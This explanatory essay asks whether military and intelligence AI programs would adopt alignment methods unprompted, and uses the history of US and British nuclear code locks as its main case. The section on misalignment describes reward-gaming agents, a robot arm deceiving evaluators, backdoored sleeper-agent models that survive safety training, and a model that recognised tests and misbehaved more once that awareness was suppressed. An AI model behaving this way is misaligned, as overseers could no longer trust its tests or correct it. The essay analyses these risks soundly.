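# Would military and intelligence AI programs adopt alignment methods without outside pressure?

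## Why state AI programs are a separate question

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations, and attack or defend computer networks. Much of this AI comes from commercial developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies train their models with alignment methods, which are techniques for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or operators intend, and for checking that it does. Companies have outside reasons to do this, since customers leave a product that misbehaves, courts award damages against its maker, and insurers charge more to cover it. A military or intelligence agency faces little of this pressure, so if it adopts alignment methods, it will mostly do so for its own reasons.

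### The commercial argument

The argument that companies will adopt alignment methods without outside pressure relies on customer demand. For example, no bank wants an AI agent that moves money for purposes the bank never chose. A developer with a proven method of preventing this would win the bank's contract, competitors would copy the method, and eventually nobody could sell an agent without it.

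Trout, Dattani and Kvist put insurers at the centre of this process in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. (They have a stake in the answer, since two of them founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards for insuring AI, and the third consults for it.) They report that small AI vendors already buy insurance to win corporate contracts, and that insurers require them to install safeguards before covering them. Microsoft made a similar promise to customers in late 2023, when it agreed to cover them against copyright claims over its Copilot tools. OpenAI, Adobe and others matched it within months. The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers profit from reducing risk because lower risk allows cheaper premiums, which attract more customers, and because each accident prevented after a policy is sold saves the insurer money.

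Self-driving cars are probably the best evidence for the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse accidents and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to commercial success. But four companies are a small sample, and a regulator imposed much of the punishment on Cruise.

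All this rests on a standard result in the economics of accident law, which Trout (2025) sets out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* If everyone is rational and well informed and the courts work, a party who must pay for the harm it causes will add precautions until one more dollar of care prevents only a dollar of harm. It will take less care if it can avoid paying for some of the harm, for instance because it has too few assets to pay damages or expects a government bailout. Insurance alone reduces care further, since insured parties have less reason to be careful. It helps only where the insurer's pricing, inspections and conditions outweigh that effect.

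The argument has gaps even for companies. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, developers are liable under American law only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the plaintiff can prove that it would have prevented the injury. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how premiums can turn good practice into an industry standard, but it is about insurers backing away from AI. Customers can reward only the safety they can see. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Want to win the AGI race?*, argued that alignment could become the main limit on deploying powerful AI, because the press, company boards, employees and officials would block any model that nobody could vouch for. Readers objected that a market pays for fixing the faults that stop a sale, which could leave a system that only appears safe.

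Even if the commercial argument succeeds and a good method becomes standard, state AI programs may not adopt it. Most of the people Aschenbrenner expected to raise the alarm would never hear of a secret program.

### Where the outside pressure is missing

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and peculiar dynamics. Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, addresses it in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*. Sullivan argues that the forces that slow and correct a new technology in civilian life are weak in the military or have the opposite effect.

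Doctors hesitate to use an unfamiliar AI tool partly because they may be liable for the result. Officers worry more that an enemy will get the tool first. In its strategy memo of January 2026, the Pentagon told its staff that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The consequences of failure also fall on others. Taxpayers pay for a failed weapons project, and a failed targeting system may harm foreign civilians, which is Sullivan's concern about Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence accelerator with government backing, lets foreign arms makers test products at the front and sends them combat data at once, without the usual months-long wait for permits. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer if those products fail.

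One of Sullivan's examples seems open to two readings. In mid-2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed separate contracts, worth up to $200 million each, with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan sees a buyer so rich that no single failure matters to it. But *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends buying from at least two independent developers to protect against misalignment. An agency with only one model has nothing comparable to check it against, and any hidden flaw in that model affects everything the agency does with it.

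Secrecy matters at least as much as cost. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, applicants sue. After an air strike, even the officers who ordered it may not know whom it killed. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Outsiders know even less because the data is classified. If they sue, the US government can use the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence on national security grounds, and other rules also limit its liability. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security.

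This removes the basis for the insurance argument. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to insure itself and too little reason to reduce the risk. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a government that its victims cannot sue.

Sullivan makes a strong case for why militaries field AI quickly and with little scrutiny. That does not mean they will field it without alignment methods, since an army in a hurry still wants weapons that work, and some failures kill its own soldiers. Market incentives may also influence military AI indirectly, because a military that buys a commercial model gets whatever alignment training the developer gave it. This influence is lost if the military has the training altered or builds its own model.

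### The argument from the chain of command

The opposing argument is that a military would care about alignment even without pressure from customers, courts or insurers, because it needs AI systems that obey. It may well prefer a system without moral scruples, but it will not want one that reads into an order something the commander never meant, or that acts outside the chain of command. Armies already drill obedience into recruits, and an armed machine that disobeys endangers its owners before anyone else.

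CNAS adds a reason to expect this interest to grow. Until recently, models were too weak for consequential work, so it mattered less whether anyone could trust them. As they improve, the gains come from giving them more access, such as broader data for an intelligence model, the open internet for a cyber operations model, or a link to command systems for a planning model. A sensible commander grants such access only to a system whose aims are not in doubt, so getting the military benefit depends on alignment.

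Militaries want AI systems that obey, but they do not always get what they want or wait for it. A commander whose enemy has a faster system may accept a less obedient one to keep up, and may also be unable to tell how well it obeys.

The argument also treats two motives as one. The first is reliability, which means the system should do its job, hit what it aims at and spare its own side. The second is command control, which means the system should act only on the orders of people with the authority to give them. A missile with perfect guidance is reliable, but it is badly controlled if any lieutenant can fire it. A drone that waits for headquarters to confirm each shot is well controlled but of little use once the enemy jams its radio. Crews and their commanders feel the need for reliability every day. Presidents and party leaders have more reason to care about command control, partly because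 it also gives them control over the officers.

### Misalignment and unreliability

Militaries have pursued reliability for decades through test and evaluation, their formal process for checking that a system works safely and as intended before and after fielding. The process is well suited to finding unreliability, meaning failure caused by a lack of competence or by faults. In 1991, for example, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software made it miss an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Making a system more capable or repairing it usually reduces such failures.

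A misaligned system, by contrast, pursues an objective other than the intended one. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to run obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It could still run the courses well, but it had learned to go right rather than get the coin, so more skill would have taken it to the wrong place faster. Similarly, if a targeting system had learned the wrong signs of an enemy, making it more capable would make it better at finding the wrong people.

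Ordinary testing can miss this, because the agent passes every test in which the coin is where it was in training. In another experiment, human evaluators watching through a camera rewarded a robotic arm for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Deliberate concealment is even harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved well until they met a particular trigger. These models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. Some models also recognise tests. In certain evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the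 model misbehaved more.

Analysts disagree about how much this should worry a military. CNAS concedes that the worst behaviour has appeared in contrived experiments rather than in ordinary use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls deception an engineering problem, and argues that a system which misreads commands would fail at minor tasks long before anybody trusted it with major ones. Careful organisations do generally adopt technology this way, but the coin experiment shows how a good record on familiar tasks can mislead, and war produces unfamiliar situations, many of them deliberately created by an enemy. A program could therefore value reliability highly, test hard for it, and still field a misaligned system.

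### Four kinds of alignment method

"Alignment" covers methods that a military would value to very different degrees. The easiest to persuade an armed force to adopt is steerability, which is how far a system follows its authorized operators' instructions and accepts correction from them. Steerability serves both motives and hardly reduces combat performance as long as the operators can reach the system. Trout and colleagues also credit part of ChatGPT's commercial success to alignment techniques that made models more steerable and hence more useful. The military version is harder to build because, as CNAS observes, the model must keep secrets from users without the right clearance and deceive an enemy when ordered to, without doing either to its own commanders.

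Resistance to tampering should appeal to the same people. It covers protection against an enemy who poisons the training data or plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger like those in the sleeper agents. Security services already think about such threats. According to CNAS, many of the tools that detect sabotage also detect misalignment, so an agency that fears foreign saboteurs may unintentionally gain some protection against misalignment.

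Hardly anyone inside a military or intelligence program has a reason to ask for refusals, meaning a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests, even from an authorized user. Developers train models to refuse so that strangers can't misuse a public product, but a military is not a stranger to its own system, and much of its lawful work involves the secrecy, deception and force that civilian training discourages. Refusals are also unreliable, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, because a model asked for a persuasive email cannot know whether the purpose is marketing or fraud. An officer could make the same objection to a model that tries to judge an air strike. Yet refusals are also the alignment method most likely to protect outsiders from the state itself.

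Tests for hidden objectives fall somewhere in between. Operators have a strong reason to look for such objectives, since they would be the first people harmed by a system with aims of its own. But the search takes scarce experts and time, it may delay a system that seems to work, and it has no visible benefit when it finds nothing. CNAS recommends exercises in which a team plays a model that is working against its operators and tries to get past their safeguards. It also warns against crude tests, because if buyers penalise every sign of bad intent in a model's written reasoning, developers may train the model to stop writing such things down. A military cannot count on the market to supply these tests, since CNAS expects competition among developers to leave alignment research short of money and people.

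### Who adopts, and the always/never dilemma

A body adopts a safeguard unprompted when it does so without outside pressure, so the answer can depend on which body is meant. It could be the operating service, which is the army, navy, air force or agency that runs the system, or the state, which also includes the political leaders and legislature above that service. If a defence minister forces a safeguard on a reluctant air force, the state has adopted it unprompted but the air force has not. If an ally or a treaty forces the minister to act, neither the state nor the air force has adopted it unprompted.

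This difference appeared early with nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* describes what planners call the always/never dilemma. Leaders wanted weapons that would always be available for use, even after a surprise attack, but that nobody could ever use by accident or without authority. These demands conflict because weapons ready to launch at any moment are more likely to go off by mistake, as the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains, while an enemy is more likely to destroy or disable heavily safeguarded ones during a crisis. Measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use are called negative control, and positive control is the assurance that authorized use will succeed. The best-known negative control is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear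 weapon without the right code.

Feaver and Geers add a demand for civilian control, where the interests of the service and the state can differ. President Eisenhower reluctantly allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without a specific order if an attack left no time to reach him. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that he would strike Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, though a civilian leader might have preferred to wait.

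How much negative control a state accepts depends on what it fears. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state at some point gives its forces the physical ability to fire, but that the timing differs. A state that trusts its communications to survive an attack can wait until late in a war, while one that expects to lose contact with its forces may give them that ability early. Theuncertain state does so because it fears weapons that fail to fire more than weapons that fire without orders.

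An AI system that loses contact with its operators poses a similar choice, since it must either stop or carry on. The parallel has limits. Feaver and Geers note that the always/never dilemma applies less well to cyber operations, because the United States prepared for nuclear war without fighting one, whereas cyber attacks are constant. Much military AI is also in daily use, so its operators see more of its failures than a missile crew could, but they bear the burden of each safeguard every day rather than only in a war that may never come.

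### A simple adoption rule

A rough rule brings these considerations together. It is an illustration, and no ministry decides this way. A program adopts a safeguard if

reduction in accident probability × loss × share of the loss the adopter bears > cost of blocked or delayed use.

Suppose a method cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, the accident would do $5 billion of harm (with deaths crudely converted into money), and the method costs $40 million a year in blocked or delayed missions. The method prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth having for the world as a whole. But a program that counts only its own losses gains from adopting the method only if it would bear more than 40 percent of the harm. If the accident would mostly hit the program's own forces, its share might be 80 percent, and it would adopt the method to save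 $80 million a year. If the victims would mostly be foreign civilians, its share might be 10 percent, and it would refuse because it would save only $10 million.

Liability increases the adopter's share of the loss. If the foreign victims in the second case could recover half of their losses in court, that share would rise from 10 to 55 percent, and the adopter would adopt after all. War can make adoption too expensive. If blocked missions cost $120 million a year instead of $40 million, even an adopter that bore the whole loss would refuse. A service and its government can also reach different decisions under the rule, because the blocked missions affect the service directly, while the government's leaders may have to answer for the accident.

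This rule gives a program little reason to adopt refusals, whatever its share. If its leaders intend the use that a model would decline, they see no accident to prevent, so they count the reduction in probability as zero. Tests for hidden objectives are hard to value because nobody knows the probability of an accident, and a program that hides its failures, sometimes from itself, will tend to guess low. Suppose the adopter with the 80 percent share believes that the method cuts the risk by half a percentage point rather than two. It then expects to save only $20 million by spending $40 million, so it rejects a safeguard that would have saved it $80 million.

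## Code locks on American nuclear weapons

The United States began fitting code locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to its nuclear weapons in 1962. PALs are a useful early test of the argument from the chain of command, which holds that armed forces want obedient weapons for their own reasons. The locks do little except help commanders control the weapons. They do not make a bomb more accurate or more likely to explode when ordered, and other devices, such as strong links, guard against accidents. If the argument is right, the American services should have welcomed PALs, but all of them objected.

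### Loose control at NATO bases

In the 1950s the United States could not politically sustain an army in Western Europe large enough to stop a Soviet invasion. It relied on nuclear weapons instead and placed many of them with its allies (Bellovin, 2004, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*). By law the weapons stayed in American custody and only the president could authorize their use.

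American custody of nuclear weapons at allied bases had become very weak by the time Kennedy took office in January 1961. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a briefing that officials gave Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, a month later. It describes a base, in a country whose name censors have removed, where two F-84F fighter-bombers stood ready to take off within five minutes with nuclear weapons on board. One American officer sat beside a telephone in the pilots' ready room, and a single American serviceman inside the fence around the aircraft had custody of both weapons. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out that the allies could take off with the bombs if they wanted to.

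Some missiles had a two-key system, in which an American and an officer of the host country both had to act before a launch. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who had studied nuclear weapons safety for six months, told Acheson that a congressman had found the American key to one of these missiles hanging on a control-room wall.

Wiesner concluded that the American military had been "operating illegally". He warned that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, would give the administration trouble. He thought Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the committee, was partly right about custody and not just obstructing.

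Members of the committee had toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In the usual version of the story, a young American sentry with a carbine was standing beside a loaded aircraft at a German airfield, and Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilot decided to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

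Stern also worried about American officers. A few enemy weapons could destroy the top command posts in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk before anyone sent the order to retaliate. He found that the military was relaxed about this because it assumed aircraft commanders would realise a war was on and attack without the order. But a commander could be wrong. Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska was only 40 miles from the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, and a pilot there who saw a mushroom cloud from a nuclear accident might think a war had started.

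### How the lock works

Agnew wanted to separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. In a January 1961 memo, he described a two-part device. A small coded receiver, buried where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart, would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right signal. The crew could send that signal by plugging into a connector near the weapon's surface.

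Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the non-nuclear engineering in American weapons, turned the idea into a working prototype. Two custodians each knew only two digits of a four-digit code. They attached a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered the code by turning the decoder's knobs. The switch inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to open.

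Later PALs used codes of six and then twelve digits. After a limited number of wrong attempts, the weapon disabled itself and had to go back to the factory. Some PALs accepted several codes, so that one message could unlock a whole group of weapons, or so that crews could practise without unlocking anything. The first locks were difficult but possible to bypass, so designers made the weapon ruin itself if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this worked.

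The locks had several possible uses, and accounts differ on which came first. Bellovin names America's allies as the original motivation. The National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents in Washington, gives two aims, which were to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to stop a "psychotic attempt" to fire one. The fullest statement from the time is Wiesner's memo to Kennedy of May 1962, which is part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four objectives in order of technical difficulty:

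1. stopping a psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

He thought existing measures met the first, at least in part. Nobody could fully achieve the last until weapons could destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

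The third objective covered American commanders as well as foreign ones, and some people inside the Air Force shared the concern. One general later recalled worrying that Thomas Power, who led SAC from 1957 to 1964, "was not stable" and could launch the force under certain conditions. Bellovin attributes the remark to Lauris Norstad, identifying him as SAC's deputy commander, but other accounts attribute it to Horace Wade, who served under Power. Wade is more likely, since Norstad was then NATO's supreme commander in Europe. The first PALs would not have restrained Power, because they were installed on weapons in Europe and most of his force was in the United States.

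### The Joint Chiefs' objection

Agnew took an early version of the lock to a closed hearing of the joint committee, where everyone agreed that it was essential. But the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines opposed it, as did Power, Norstad and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services). "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," the Joint Chiefs argued. They put readiness first and considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe" given the missions they had to perform. Bellovin adds that officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them.

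The Joint Chiefs' objection had some merit for a single weapon, because a lock is one more part that can break and a locked weapon is useless if the code never arrives. Wiesner thought the risk of breakage was minor, since the device was simple and by 1962 most people agreed that it would not make the weapons less reliable. He treated getting the code to the crew as a matter of communications and management. A crew was supposed to wait for an order before firing anyway, and any link that could carry the order could also carry a code.

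Wiesner's reply works as long as headquarters survives and can reach its forces. It is weaker for the case that worried planners most, a surprise attack that destroys the high command. A commander could then have Eisenhower's advance permission to fire but no code to unlock the weapon. The services were defending their ability to act when cut off. In terms of the adoption rule, they gave great weight to the harm of blocked use and saw little risk for the locks to reduce.

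Wiesner answered this too, twice in the memo. Any level of command could hold the code, he wrote, including the American officer guarding the weapon in the field. If circumstances required it, the government could give that officer the combination and return to exactly the readiness and control that existed in 1962. This made the lock much easier to accept, but it also meant that the protection depended on who held the code, which neither the hardware nor Kennedy's order would determine.

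### Kennedy's order

After reading the joint committee's report, Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted whether American control of these weapons was legal, and he and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, kept the halt in place until plans for PALs were under way.

Wiesner then gave him five options for a crash program, with estimates from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons.

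| Option | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
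| 5 | Option 4, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). It put American units under the same control as allied ones. If he had worried only about allies, the third option would have been enough, and it would have cost less than half as much.

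The order also required the Atomic Energy Commission to work urgently on more advanced locks, because Wiesner had acknowledged the shortcomings of the first ones. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened to a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the bomb needed to work. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch artillery shells, crews would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if someone broke in. Wiesner had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that presented special difficulties because it was so small and likely to be near the front.

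### Thirty-five years of installation

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some weapons had locks but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. In March 1963, the National Security Council was still giving the lock program the highest national priority in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), so some accounts cannot be right that the locks had all been installed in Europe by September 1962.

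NSAM 160 did not cover Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Department of Defense postponed deciding whether to give them PALs until officials had considered a feasibility report (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). That November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for setting nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of those for permissive links.

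The program for Europe was changing as well. President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection on nuclear command, lists a letter of 22 July 1964 from the deputy secretary of defence to Bundy about a "modified installation" of PALs on various weapons. Wiesner's completion date was August 1964, so the Pentagon appears to have been still revising the plan a month before the work was due to be finished.

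In 1974, ten years after that deadline, James Schlesinger, then secretary of defence, learned that many tactical weapons in Europe still had no PALs. He found out because of a dangerous quarrel, though accounts of it differ. In one version, two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, were close to fighting each other, and some of their commanders wanted to get hold of the American weapons stored on their soil. Bellovin describes a standoff over the weapons between the army and the air force of one of the two countries. In either version, this was the danger that the joint committee had warned about in 1961. The military took another two years to finish fitting the locks.

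Even then, many of the locks were the mechanical combination type that Wiesner had accepted only as a stopgap. About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had these locks in 1981, and the last of them remained until 1987. Nobody seems to have hurried to replace them, since they met the requirement on paper.

The Air Force had coded controls on its bombers and strategic missiles by about 1977. The Navy resisted longest. Kennedy's order had included bombs on carriers in European waters, but Navy weapons at sea generally had no active PALs for decades. Submarine-based missiles had no coded control until 1997. Until then, a submarine crew could launch without a code from shore, though it needed several keys and the cooperation of many people.

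The Navy had the best case for refusing PALs. No foreign troops shared custody of a submarine's missiles, and no one could steal them without taking the submarine. Communication was also much harder than at an air base, since one of the radio systems that reach submerged submarines carries only about one bit a minute, according to Bellovin. A PAL on a submarine would therefore have addressed a smaller risk of theft or seizure, with a greater chance of blocking an authorized launch. But it would also have protected against a crew that decided to launch on its own, which the Navy's procedures relied on the crew itself to prevent.

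### The eight zeros

The Minuteman missiles eventually got a different kind of lock. It was outside the warhead, on a panel in the underground centre where a crew controlled its missiles. The panel had eight small wheels for entering digits, and the missiles would not respond to a launch command until the crew had used the panel to enable them.

Bruce Blair, later a prominent critic of American nuclear policy, was a Minuteman launch officer. According to the National Park Service, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was responsible for 10 missiles, with backup duty for 40 more. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that SAC had "quietly decided" to set the locks to 00000000 because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one. Crews followed a launch checklist that required them to make sure nobody had accidentally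 dialled in any other digit. When Blair told Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Johnson, about this, McNamara was outraged. He had believed that he had personally seen to the locks and that they were essential to central control.

The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history website, the Pentagon added that crews must first enable a missile and then command the launch from two separate control centres, using codes that are not stored in either.

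Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. In the manual in force in June 1973, the wheels are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist includes turning the enable switch but not entering a code first. The March 1978 manual includes a step for inserting an unlock code. Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, according to which SAC needed to end the control centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them. The code would then arrive with the launch order.

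The official history matters more than the zeros because it is SAC's own statement that, before the change, control centres held everything they needed to launch. That would be just as serious if the code had been a different number. The Pentagon's denial does not contradict this. The denial would be true if no crew had ever enabled a missile for a real launch. It might also be true in a narrower technical sense, because turning the switch released a "secure code" to another panel, and that code may not have been the row of zeros on the wheels. The reply describes the two-step procedure that SAC adopted in 1977, so it is not evidence about earlier years.

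The manuals and the official history show what crews could do, but not who chose the zeros or why. Only Blair's word supports the claim that SAC chose them to get around the safeguard. He was a witness for about two years of the period from 1962 to 1977, although he said that thousands of former crew members could confirm his account. His claim does not mean that one deranged officer could have started a war, because two officers had to act together and a second control centre had to join them. The zeros removed the barrier against crews who conspired and against intruders who took over their posts.

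It is also unclear whether SAC disobeyed anyone. NSAM 160 did not apply to Minuteman, and a year after Kennedy signed it the Pentagon had still not decided what to do about those missiles. Nextgov describes Blair as accusing the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's directive, which is a more defensible charge than violating its terms. McNamara's ignorance may matter most for the question of adoption. While he was responsible for the whole force, he thought the safeguard was working, and he apparently went on thinking so for about forty years.

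Blair gave two accounts of how the Air Force came to activate the locks. In 2004 he wrote that he had lobbied the Air Force after leaving it and had co-written a 1977 article on nuclear terrorism that called for activating the locks, and he noted that the Air Force activated them that year. In 2015 he gave a less flattering reason, which has better documentary support. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer launch crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC planned to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. This would break the rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons, so SAC introduced a real code to make up for the missing supervision. SAC called the program Rivet Save.

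### What softened the resistance

Rivet Save is one of several cases in which the military accepted a lock because it made something else possible. In Europe, locks made it possible to place weapons nearer the front. A nuclear shell is most useful close to the enemy, but advancing Soviet troops could capture it there and fire it back. Weapons in a few well-guarded depots are safer from capture, but they are easy targets. With PALs, the Army could spread its weapons out and move them forward in a crisis without giving up control of them. Bellovin credits this with persuading the generals.

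This undermines the Joint Chiefs' argument that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. They were thinking of a weapon that stayed where it was. A lock could make the whole force readier, even if each weapon took a little longer to arm, by allowing commanders to put weapons in places that would otherwise have been too risky.

Kennedy also had leverage, because officers who wanted more weapons in allied hands had to wait until plans for PALs were under way. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the locks from its own budget, so the services did not have to give up anything else. The name may have helped a little. The usual story is that officials chose "permissive" to soothe the military, in place of an original that Bellovin gives as "Prohibited Action Link" and others remember as "prescribed" or "proscribed". If so, they chose it early, since Stern was already using "permissive"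 at the briefing in February 1961.

The services were quick to improve command and control when they saw a military use for it. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) found in their official history for the Pentagon, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, that most of the pressure for better systems between 1954 and 1960 came from the services, especially the commands that would do the fighting. Above all, they wanted faster reactions without a loss of reliability, and they accepted spiralling costs and technical risks to get them. But the government relaxed civilian custody of the bombs, which it had rigidly defended in the early years, "with surprising speed" as military needs and the Soviet threat grew.

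SAC even adopted a form of negative control in those years, which it called "positive control". Bombers that took off on warning of an attack would turn back unless they received an order to continue. Like the locks near the front, this restraint made SAC readier, because its bombers could take off early without committing the country to war.

### Who adopted the locks

The military services adopted permissive action links under outside pressure. Civilian laboratories designed the locks, a congressional committee promoted them and a president ordered them. The services objected, then took more than a decade to finish installing them in Europe. The closest to an exception was Strategic Air Command, which replaced its panels in 1977 to save on crews.

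The American state as a whole did adopt PALs without outside pressure. It had no customers to lose, and no insurer or court required the locks. The law that worried Kennedy and Wiesner was American law. Foreign governments had some interest in the matter. Italy, for instance, wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, but a lock whose code the Americans controlled did not give it one, and allies were among the people the locks were meant to stop. American leaders wanted PALs because they wanted to decide for themselves whether a nuclear war began. They cared enough about preventing unauthorized launches to offer the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971.

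That motive did not extend to restraining the president. A PAL stops pilots, generals, allies and thieves from using a weapon without the code, but the president can have the code sent whenever he chooses. Among alignment methods, it most resembles steerability and is nothing like refusal.

The state also needed people who could see the problem and had no stake in denying it. Holifield's committee had clearance to learn about the weapons and could send members to the bases, and Agnew worked for a laboratory that did not answer to the generals. Nobody in a similar position seems to have checked the Minuteman panels, and Minuteman crews could launch without an outside code until SAC had its own reason to change the panels.

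## Why other nuclear states adopted locks or refused them

Kennedy overruled objections from every American service when he ordered code locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. In Britain, the Royal Navy objected to locks in much the same terms and got its way. Some other states fitted locks, while others kept warheads away from the soldiers who would fire them. None had customers or insurers to satisfy, so the differences must come from the enemies they faced and how much their leaders trusted their own officers.

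### Britain and its trusted officers

Britain never fitted PALs to its WE.177 nuclear bombs, which the Royal Air Force first received in 1966 and which were withdrawn by 1998. Britain had 270 of them by 1977, according to Walker (2019), in *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*, and had deployed them in Germany, in Cyprus and at sea as well as at home. Officials had planned to fit PALs but shelved the plan after the Navy objected, according to WSWS (2007), a socialist news site retelling a BBC investigation. WSWS describes the Navy as deeply insulted and reports its reply that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances. WSWS is a partisan, second-hand source, but the political scientist Giles Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, quotes a similar line from the same BBC programme,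 that the Navy's officers "should be trusted".

The Navy objected to the suggestion that its officers might disobey, but locks also guard against mistakes and theft, which loyalty doesn't prevent. An obedient officer can still wrongly believe that a war has begun, like the pilot in Nebraska who sees a mushroom cloud. American officers had taken similar offence, so the two militaries differed less than their governments did. Kennedy had a specific reason for alarm, because American bombs were loaded on other countries' aircraft.

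Submarines have carried Britain's strategic weapons since 1969 and all its nuclear weapons since 1998. Only the prime minister may order a launch. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes how the order passes through a naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, and down a chain in which two people authenticate it at every stage. On board, two officers authenticate it again, and the captain and second-in-command open a safe that holds codes and the firing trigger. The crew therefore has everything it needs to fire. According to WSWS, the BBC found that this was deliberate, so that a submarine could still retaliate if the government in London no longer existed.

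Each new British prime minister writes orders for submarine commanders to follow after a catastrophic nuclear attack on Britain, and every submarine carries a copy in a safe. The commander opens them only after establishing that such an attack has happened. One of the last tests, which takes several days, is whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme has gone off the air, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog about nuclear weapons. Past prime ministers' options included firing, not firing, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under allied command. No physical device forces a commander to wait for the radio test.

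In November 2007, after the BBC's report, the Ministry of Defence defended the arrangement, saying that safeguards like PALs were "not relevant" to submarines (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). It said that launching a missile takes a coordinated effort by key people in a crew of 150, and that the submarine's command must first be satisfied that the prime minister has given the order. A lone madman could not fire a Trident missile, but the ministry did not say how many of the crew were key people. On American submarines four officers take part in a launch, according to Lewis and Tertrais, and the Americans still added a coded control in about 1997.

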